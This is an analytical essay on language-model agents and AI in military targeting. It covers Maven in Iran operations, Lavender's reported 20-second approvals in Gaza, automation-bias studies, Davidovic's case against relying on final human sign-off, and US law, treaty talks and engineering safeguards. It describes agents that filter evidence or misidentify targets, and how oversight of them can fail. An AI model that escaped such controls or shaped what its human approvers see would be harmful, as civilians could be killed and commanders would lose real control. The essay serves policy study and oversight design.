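Officials have answered the concern about speed with assurances. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. In April he said that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Neither statement gives how many people approved strikes, how long they took or how often they refused. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the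 War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target, and reports analysts' concern that errors will increase as review time shrinks.

Congress has had trouble getting more detail in public. The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing on 5 March, transcribed in *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). According to Senator Mark Kelly's office, in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, Kelly asked Major General Steven Marks whether AI was assisting targeting decisions in the operation. Marks offered a classified briefing. Kelly then said his next question, about what human oversight exists when a drone selects or confirms a target, would also have to wait for the closed session. He was asking mainly about LUCAS attack drones, so even a full answer might not have covered packages prepared in Maven.

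A published refusal rate would help outsiders, but it wouldn't show whether approvers refused the right packages. Suppose 20 of 1,000 packages are wrong and approvers refuse 20. They could catch every error, or fewer than one on average if they refuse at random. The refusal rate is 2% in both cases, so outsiders would also need to know why approvers refused and what later turned out to be at each site.

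### The disputed 20 seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, an AI-based system that the Israeli military used to identify targets for assassination, according to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account. The accounts don't describe Lavender as a language-model agent, but its users also had to decide whether to approve a machine's selections.

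Longreads (2024), summarising Yuval Abraham's original article, reports that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male, and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". Common Dreams quotes another source, identified as B., who said a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

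The Israeli military disputes this account. In a response quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts must independently verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The Conversation also cites an earlier Middle East Eye report in which an Israeli intelligence source called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

These accounts may describe different things, since the sources describe what some officers did and the military describes what its rules require. Officers could have ignored the rule, or another team could have done a longer check before or after the 20 seconds. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly compatible and asks whether anyone did this second check before the targets went to the team that handles strikes. If nobody did, the approver failed the tests of information and time. At 20 seconds each,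 one officer could approve 180 names an hour, but checking a target's sex gives almost no evidence of whether he is a fighter.

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the initial reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They interpret Israel's use of Lavender as reflecting the confidence levels its commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. The footnote gives no review times of its own, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Much of the original concern also remains under their explanation, because if commanders accepted a lower confidence level, they made the important decision when they set it, before an officer looked at any particular name.

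### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Having enough time helps only if approvers use it to question the recommendation. An early warning came from tests of a simple decision aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk cruise missile in flight. The tests revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation didn't necessarily improve controllers' performance. In a related test of strike planning, people used the automation more often under time pressure, though the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem. The engineer Mary Cummings later argued, in a paper with a military emphasis, that decision-support systems are especially prone to ethical problems over automation and accountability (Cummings, 2006, *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*).

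Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an aid described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could switch their answer. After AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. This pattern suggests that slight familiarity with AI may lead to more deference than none, although switching wasn't always an error, since some of the advice was correct.

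In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

Those percentages make both groups look more careful than they were, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the other group. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years later and were mostly men from one country's army.

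In the same experiment, the rate at which cadets and the public rejected correct advice, about 45% for both, looks inflated. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. These therefore appear to include trials in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to switch. The real rate of distrust could be much lower.

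*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then returned without its symbol, and they had to recall which it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67% in the second (423 participants). In the first experiment, these disagreements lowered accuracy from about 72% to 54%. People reversed their answer 65% of the time even when the disagreement came from a machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

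The difference from West Point probably has a lot to do with whether people could check the answer. The cadets could look at a wing and a guide, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory and were little more than 50% confident in it. Deferring to a seemingly competent adviser isn't foolish in that position. An approver with a few selected images and no quick way to see the rest is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. But Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to model military procedures, and their participants were university students and people recruited online, so the 58% and 67% aren't estimates for trained staff.

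People defer to human advisers too. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced a fictional war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 30 cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost the same with either adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some might have changed anyway. Still, the result suggests presenting the case for waiting next to the case for striking, because the cadets were so responsive to whichever argument they had heard last.

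Training won't solve all of this. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the machine's answer, a method that reduced overtrust in a study of meal planning. But participants in Holbrook's own research answered first and still deferred to the machine, so the method may help only when people have evidence to think about.

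The recipient of a finished package doesn't get a first attempt at identifying the object, because the word "launcher" is already at the top. A lawyer or a second officer could look at unlabelled images first, just as an analyst can build a practice file without seeing the agent's draft. If that took two minutes, ten approvers with six minutes per package would have time for it, but a single approver with 86 seconds would not.

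## Is human control at the final approval enough?

An approver with more time and some unlabelled images would catch more mistakes, but the agent would still have chosen where the drone looked and which vehicles reached the list. How much that matters depends on what people want from the human decision. Some want a person who can answer for the strike. Others want fewer civilian deaths, or think it wrong to kill anyone unless another human has considered the case. Investigators can hold a commander responsible for a strike even if she had no real chance of getting it right, but that does not protect anyone.

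### The case for one responsible approver

US officials have defended their use of AI in Iran by saying that humans make the final decisions. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress, similarly argued in its 2021 report that US forces can use AI-enabled weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorises the use and engineers have designed and tested the systems properly.

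Requiring a named person to approve each strike gives investigators someone to question, and a commander who expects those questions has a reason to ask about the target beforehand. Outsiders can also check fairly easily whether a person signed. Commanders have always relied on other people's work that they couldn't redo themselves, so it would be odd to demand that they re-examine every image just because software prepared the file.

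But the commission's position also depends on testing, since it judged the Pentagon's existing procedures capable of ensuring that weapons are safe and reliable. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially, and that their opacity limits evaluation further. If that's right, the approver has to catch what the tests missed. She is badly placed to do so, because she can't tell from a single case that an agent mislabels one barn in fifty.

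Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't shorten the time for checking targets and then use the lack of time as an excuse. On that view, a headquarters that leaves an approver 86 seconds is partly responsible for what she misses.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asks Congress for a stronger kind of approval, in which the operator has "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This would rule out rubber-stamping, but it doesn't settle who selects the information. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that the answer can't be reduced to "who clicks last". House Democrats similarly asked Hegseth in their March letter whether humans review the AI's work "and at what point", Common Dreams reports.

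The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't say that this judgement belongs at the final approval. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that Hegseth's January strategy "apparently removed" this requirement, though Americans for Responsible Innovation still treated the directive as current in June. The directive also focuses on weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, while much of the AI in the Iran war helped staff plan strikes.

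### Control was never in one place

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that debates about meaningful human control focus too much on the operator and the weapon. Militaries exercise control through the whole targeting process, including planning, intelligence, legal review and execution. She calls this distributed control. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, and relies on other people to identify it, supply its coordinates and estimate civilian harm. If only the moment of release counted, many ordinary air strikes carried out before militaries used AI would have lacked human control.

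Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli developed the idea for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in *The Human Element in Decisions about the Use of Force* (2020). They followed human decisions from the strategic level, where political leaders set aims, through operational planning to the tactical level, where units carry out an attack.

The idea that control is spread across many people and steps describes real staff work better than the idea of a single deciding moment. It also weakens the officials' assurance that a human will give final approval, because that approval doesn't replace the control people exercised at earlier steps. But an official could misuse the idea to defend automating almost anything. If control lies in the whole process, no single step seems essential, so the official can automate them one at a time while pointing to the people who remain at the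 others.

A rough calculation shows how unevenly the selection of targets can be split between agent and commander. Suppose 1,000 vehicles move overnight, the agent reports 12 and the commander approves strikes on 11. Cutting 1,000 candidates to 12 takes about 6.4 halvings, since $\log_2(1000/12) \approx 6.4$, and cutting 12 to 11 takes about 0.13. By this measure, the agent did 98% of the selecting.

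The measure doesn't account for how hard each choice was. Most of the 988 vehicles were probably ordinary cars that anyone would have left out, and the commander's one refusal may have saved a family. But the measure does show that a person can approve every strike and still do very little of the selecting.

### Responding to reasons, and tracing results to people

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions:

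- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person can also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

A system can fail both conditions even when a person gives the final approval. In the barn example, the commander cares whether a family is in the farmhouse. If the agent never checks the farmhouse and proposes the same bomb either way, the system isn't responding to her reasons. A system could also meet both conditions without a person approving each shot. A ship's missile defences might do so if they fire only at incoming missiles over empty sea and the officer who switches them on knows their limits well.

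Testers could use a simulator to measure whether the family's presence changes what the agent proposes. They would run the barn case 100 times with the farmhouse empty and 100 times with the family inside and some sign of them that a sensor could detect. If the agent proposed the large bomb in 60 of the empty-house runs and 58 of the occupied ones, the family's presence would have made almost no difference to its proposals.

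A language model might do well on such a test. A conventional scheduler can't respond to a family that its engineers left out of its model, but an agent might infer from "avoid civilian harm" that somebody should look at the house. So agents could improve tracking but make tracing harder. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require one person who both understands the system and knows that she will have to answer for the strike. The commander knows she is answerable but may not understand the language model, and the engineer who understands it doesn't know about this barn. Frequent model changes would make it even harder to find someone who meets both requirements.

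### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic makes the most direct case against relying on final human approval. She argues that the features that make agents useful also transfer two kinds of authority from people to software. Normative authority is the right and power to make morally and legally important choices. Epistemic authority, in her use, is the right and obligation to form the beliefs behind those choices.

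| Feature | What an agent might do | What people no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Send another sensor without going back to the operator | When there is enough evidence, and when to ask a person |
| Interpretation | Link a report of vehicles near a tree line at dusk to heat readings from the night before, and flag a threat | What the evidence means |
| Goal-directedness | Replace some sub-goals after losing radio contact | What the commander's order now requires |
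| Memory | Raise the threat level of a quiet sector because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush | Which past cases affect the new one |

Memory also makes the agent's work harder to review. If the agent treats two situations differently when they look the same to a reviewer, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the difference came from information in the agent's memory or from a mistake.

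Her argument against the final sign-off then runs as follows:

1. People disagree about what human control is for. Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. But at a minimum, human judgement has to form part of an ordinary explanation of why something happened. It isn't enough that the strike wouldn't have happened without a signature.
2. Two things mainly explain why forces strike one target and not another: the intentions behind the operation, and the data that identify the targets and the means to attack them.
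3. An agent that combines the data and manages the battle processes both.
4. Human judgement in that part of the kill chain therefore no longer explains the outcome, and the agent can't meet the minimum standard.

She applies this conclusion to a subset of language-model agents in lethal uses, under current and foreseeable conditions.

Her analogy is a police officer who gives a prosecutor part of the evidence in a murder case. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was in the area and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent person. Although the prosecutor wrote and submitted the charges, the officer's omission best explains the mistake.

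One of the three objections Davidovic answers is that people exercise enough judgement when they design and test the agent. She accepts that people needn't decide every step, but argues that design is too remote when the agent sets its own sub-goals and uses its memory to change its plan. Neither the developer's intent nor the commander's would then explain a particular strike.

Critics might also propose that people supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent makes too many decisions for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI system to interpret them. The supervisor would be judging whether the software was performing as expected, which takes different training from judging a target. She leaves open whether such supervision could be enough.

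She doesn't consider reasoning over a subset of the data that an agent has selected to be human judgement in any substantive sense. She uses the example of the prosecutor to answer those who will say that the agent works much earlier in the process and a person still chooses the target.

The argument is persuasive about what the agent leaves out, but its conclusion is too strong. What explains an event depends on the alternative it is compared with. The agent explains why the barn was on the list when a similar barn wasn't. But the commander's judgement may well explain why she struck at once instead of waiting for another look, if she knew she could wait. A final decision can therefore explain part of an outcome, though it seldom explains the kind of failure that occurred at Minab.

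Davidovic also overstates how much the language model must control. She says the model would have to interpret even explicit rules that programmers write for when to consult a person. That's true of rules in the model's instructions, but ordinary software can hold every drone command until an officer releases it, whatever text the model generates. She later recommends keeping some parts of the control software free of interpretation by a language model, which suggests that designers can keep some of the initiative with people.

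Those proposals are more moderate than her conclusion. She thinks a ban on agents for data fusion and intelligence analysis is unrealistic because their use is already spreading. She recommends new tests, including tests of people and agents working together, and much stronger oversight. She also wants limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and thinks these limits should depend on why people wanted that judgement in the first place.

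She also recommends that safety plans stop centring on human control where it can't be effective. She calls a nominal sign-off "window-dressing" that distracts from better protections. The danger is that a defence ministry could remove the person and neglect the other protections. Even a weak check has some value until someone has built and tested a better one.

### Human staffs filter evidence too

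Human staff also filter what a commander sees. Analysts drop reports, planners discard options, and a briefing officer may summarize an 80-page folder in three sentences. If selecting evidence were enough to defeat control, few commanders would ever have had control. This is a good objection, so the case against agents has to rest on how their filtering differs from that of human staff.

An agent's steps are easier to inspect than a human analyst's. Software can save every search the agent runs and every record it opens, but nobody can replay what an analyst noticed. Testers can also change one record and run the agent again, which they can't do with an analyst who has already seen the answer. It is harder to learn why the agent preferred one record over another. Neither an agent's explanation nor an analyst's is fully reliable, but colleagues can question the analyst further, and the analyst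 may mention a doubt that nobody asked about.

An analyst who leaves a contrary report out of a target file knows that a superior may ask about it later, and knowing this can improve the file before anyone reads it. A language-model agent has no career to lose and can't stand trial, so someone else has to answer for the omission.

The law already deals with a version of Davidovic's prosecutor. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a duty to find out about evidence the police hold that favours the accused. This duty is reasonable because a prosecutor can question the officer and look through the file. A commander could have a similar duty to find out about evidence an agent discarded, but only if the system keeps that evidence and her staff have time to search it.

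Suppose 40 schools stand on the sites of former military bases, and a different analyst studies each one. If each analyst independently has an even chance of noticing the change, they will miss about 20, but at least one will almost certainly notice and can warn the others. A single agent that handles all the sites in the same way may miss all 40, leaving nobody to raise the alarm, though once someone finds the fault, one correction can fix every file. The contrast is less sharp in practice because real analysts also share blind spots, especially if they use the same old database.

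The comparison therefore shows that when a command replaces analysts with an agent, it also loses the questioning, fear of consequences and variety of views that helped to catch bad filtering. The command has to replace these deliberately, even if human filtering is not always better.

### The case for a ban, and the September 2026 hearing

Mary Cummings, who earlier studied automation bias in missile control, reached a stricter conclusion in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Her main argument is that generative models are unreliable. They can produce false output that looks plausible, and in a weapon such errors could kill civilians or friendly troops.

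Davidovic cites the paper, but her argument doesn't depend on how often agents make mistakes. If tests showed that an agent misidentified far fewer targets than any human staff, Cummings's case would be much weaker, but Davidovic would still object that no person's judgement explained the strike. Someone who cares mostly about civilian lives should find reliability the more important issue and be willing to change their mind if good evidence emerges. There is no such evidence for targeting in the public record yet.

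A ban's effect would also depend on what "weapon control" covers. If the term means steering or firing a weapon, the barn agent could select the vehicle, direct the drone and draft three attacks without violating the ban. If it includes any output that helps to aim a weapon, the ban would cover much of what the Pentagon is building, and officials would have to decide whether a summary of an intelligence report counts.

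On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on these issues. Witnesses told members that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA; Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch; Anna Mysyshyn, director of the Institute for Innovative Governance; Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Joe Chapa, who studies applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None is a serving Pentagon official or software supplier, the people best placed to describe how long reviews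 take and what approvers see. The testimony is therefore better evidence of what informed critics fear than of how a US headquarters reviews a strike package.

The commission's record includes an August 2026 *New York Times* report with a headline about a drone "guided entirely by A.I." that killed three Ukrainians. It also includes Yuval Abraham's article on Lavender, which reports that officers approved names after about 20 seconds. A rule requiring a person to approve each target could prevent attacks in which software alone makes the choice, but it would not prevent the 20-second approvals, because they already comply with it.

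### Who answers for the middle steps

If control is distributed, an agent at one step doesn't necessarily break it. But that step still has to be a decision point for someone. For the barn, that might mean:

| What the agent does | Who answers for it | What that person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses which vehicles to report | The officer who set the cutoff | Find out how many launchers it misses, and change it |
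| Chooses where the drone looks | The collection manager | See which looks the agent skipped, and send the drone back |
| Chooses between conflicting records | A senior analyst | Open both, and overrule the agent before the package moves on |
| Drafts the options | The operations officer | Add others, including waiting |
| Does all of these in sequence | One officer responsible for the whole chain | Test it on cases with known answers, and stop it |

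The last row covers failures that no single step causes, such as when two reasonable settings together left the farmhouse unobserved. Only someone who examines the whole chain is likely to notice such failures.

These duties take up some of the time the agent was meant to save. A command could assign all five to the same busy major, but the table would then list formal responsibilities that provide little control in practice.

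When many people contribute to a result, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Spreading responsibility can also make each person less careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches a wrong label half the time. If five reviewers rely on each other and each one's chance of catching it falls to 10%, together they catch it only about 41% of the time, even if their checks are independent.

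Something like this happened at Minab without an agent, when reviewers left the old label in place and some staff counted on Maven to flag it. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop* warns that AI in the kill chain creates "significant new risks for accountability". Agents could make responsibility harder to assign, because a supplier, an administrator and an analyst can each truthfully say they didn't choose the target.

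Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The approver of a finished package could easily become one, because her name is on the order, while the cutoff, the drone's priorities and the choice of records may not be attributed to anyone.

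A command could reduce both problems by recording who is responsible for each of the five duties before an operation starts. Each person would sign for a specific claim, such as "this cutoff misses about four launchers in ten", rather than for the whole strike. The approver would remain responsible for deciding to attack on the evidence in front of her and for asking about gaps she could see. If the cutoff turned out to miss eight launchers in ten, investigators would start with the officer who signed for it.

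## Which rules and safeguards apply to agents in the targeting chain?

No public US rule appears to require an officer to sign off on the cutoff an agent uses or the records it chooses. Most rules on military AI deal with weapons. An agent that finds a launcher, directs an unarmed drone and drafts three attack plans would not ordinarily count as a weapon, even though the strike may depend on everything it does.

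### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It tells the services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has never had a clear definition, but some of the other requirements are more concrete:

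- A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off.
- The relevant staff must be able to audit the technology and its data sources.
- Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test later changes too.
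- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Some supervised systems that defend a base or ship from incoming attacks are exempt.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon system, which seems to leave out both the drone watching the barn and the agent directing it. It would cover targeting software built into an armed drone, so the same language model could be covered on one machine and not on another. If a supplier substantially changed the algorithms of an approved autonomous weapon, officials might have to repeat the senior review. The directive doesn't require such a review when a supplier replaces the model that writes target packages.

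CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would close this gap. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a smaller revision. The CSIS proposal would be hard to put into practice because someone would have to decide where the kill chain begins, and even a program that translates intercepted messages may contribute to a strike.

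The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive reprints, apply to its AI capabilities in general, including agents. They call for auditable methods, well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. But they set no limit on error rates and name no official who must approve an agent before a headquarters uses it.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. An opinion article that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, urged officials to build human control into the systems themselves instead of arguing over definitions. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by late November, although it could have issued one unannounced.

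The memorandum calls for an update that respects the chain of command, but doesn't specify whether the directive should cover software that only makes recommendations. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter a week later how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this fast, but officials could also use each review to weaken the rules.

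### What the law of war asks of planners

The law of war doesn't depend on whether a piece of software counts as a weapon. It binds the people who use it, and three of its duties bear directly on targeting:

- **Distinction:** they may attack only fighters and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, the last question in a collateral damage estimate.
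- **Precaution:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be a military one.

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the three main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts the core of all three duties as binding.

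The phrase "plan or decide" covers staff officers as well as the commander who signs. People still have the duty to verify a target if an agent does the verification work, which is another reason to name an officer for each of the agent's steps.

"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, which include the available technology. If comparing a site with current public maps takes an analyst half an hour, a commander under attack might reasonably skip it. If software can do it in a second, skipping it is much harder to justify. Agents could therefore raise the standard of care the law demands, at least for the checks they do well.

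### What Congress has passed and proposed

Existing legislation adds few safeguards for agents. Section 1061, apparently part of the fiscal 2026 defence act, requires the defence secretary to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09, according to AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*. A system outside the directive needs no waiver, so Congress would receive no notice about the barn agent.

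Members of Congress introduced several broader bills in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March, would bar AI from controlling a nuclear launch and restrict its use in monitoring people in the United States. According to Congress.wiki's summary, *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), it would also prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight and a written waiver that the defence secretary can't delegate. If a commander approves each strike, the Pentagon could argue that the force isn't autonomous and the ban doesn't apply.

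The bill that comes closest to covering agents is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026). Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced it on 16 July with three colleagues, including the Republican Tom Barrett. It would apply to any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", an undefined term that could well include Maven. The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

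The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any lethal decision. Any one of these is enough, so a 20-second approval could satisfy the requirement. The bill exempts missile defences, where there may be no time for a person to approve each shot.

For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would also have to verify every target. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* describes this as a check against a non-AI source, but the text is looser and requires "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". An agent's summary might qualify if an analyst had added a paragraph, and so might an old human label like the one at Minab. Congress could fix this by requiring recent evidence that doesn't derive from the record under review.

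After a year, the Pentagon would have to report how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, but the bill doesn't require it to report how many mistaken targets they had caught. Officials could therefore detail the procedures' drawbacks and omit their benefits, which would make the report a poor basis for deciding whether to extend the verification rule.

The fiscal 2027 defence act is the likeliest route for any of this to become law, because Congress passes such an act every year. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would write the directive's review process into law and require:

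- ways for operators to supervise a system, intervene, end its operation and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- an assessment of how AI use affects essential military skills

The committee would also forbid the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), it would essentially ban AI from applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". This repeats the directive's vague phrase, but the record-keeping and incident repository would give investigators concrete information. The House committee's much shorter version requires the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind and leaves most of the details to officials.

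Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Senator Jack Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee. The Senate text largely follows a bill that he and Senator Chris Coons wrote. If the negotiators drop the Senate text, Reed will probably be well placed to try again after the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

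### The treaty talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its experts' 2025 working draft described such a weapon, roughly, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. The draft also relied on context-appropriate human judgement and control, a phrase that Davidovic adopts. An agent that prepares a strike package for a commander would probably fall outside the draft's description of an autonomous weapon, even if the commander has little left to decide.

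The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate. Under it, government experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal treaty negotiations, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus.

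Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had backed in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both reactions are reasonable, because states have agreed to draft something after more than ten years of talks, but any one of them can still prevent it from becoming binding.

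### What each engineering safeguard costs

Most of the control over an agent will therefore come from how commands build and run it. To compare how much time safeguards take, suppose a command has ten approvers who each have ten hours a day and together review 200 new packages a day, which allows 30 minutes per package. The other times below are also assumptions, chosen to show which safeguards take little time.

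**Stops fixed in code**, such as the block on packages with expired records and the hold on drone commands, guard against an agent that misreads or ignores its instructions. The stops themselves take almost no time, but they create work for people. If 5% of packages have expired records and each takes an analyst an hour to recheck, the command needs ten hours of analysts' time a day. An officer who takes two minutes over each of 60 drone movements spends two hours in total and delays each movement by at least two minutes.

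A stop relies on the data in the field it checks, so the software will let an old record through if someone has entered yesterday's date on it. Officers also need a way to override a stop in an emergency, but they will start overriding it routinely if it blocks too many good packages. Requiring a named commander to give a reason for each override should slow that down.

**Limited permissions** guard against actions that nobody expected the agent to take. An agent might be able to read the no-strike list but not remove an entry, and to move unarmed drones within one valley but not forward a strike order. These limits cause no inconvenience until the agent needs to do something outside them, and then a person has to do it, perhaps in the middle of the night. Permissions can't stop an agent from misinterpreting what it is allowed to read, so they do little to prevent a wrong identification.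 They are still among the most worthwhile safeguards for the inconvenience they cause, because they limit harm from failures that the designers didn't foresee.

**Evidence trails** reveal discarded records, repeated casualty estimates and sensor looks that never happened. They are easy to save but slow to review. An approver who spends one minute per package on a short list of gaps and changes needs more than three hours for 200 packages. The Senate's requirement to record the "logic" of target selection is hard to meet with a language model because its later explanations are unreliable. A record of inputs, tool calls and outputs would be more dependable.

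The Pentagon already has similar requirements for AI-written software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a policy in force since 8 September treats AI-generated code as unverified. People must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. There is no public equivalent for text that an agent writes in a target folder, though errors there could do at least as much harm as errors in code.

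**Requiring independent sources** is the only one of these measures aimed directly at a wrong label that every later check has copied. It also takes the most time. If an analyst spends 20 minutes per package examining fresh evidence without seeing the label, 200 packages take about 67 hours, or roughly seven analysts working ten hours each. There may be no time for this if a launcher could leave in ten minutes, so the commander would have to decide whether the threat justifies an attack on weaker evidence.

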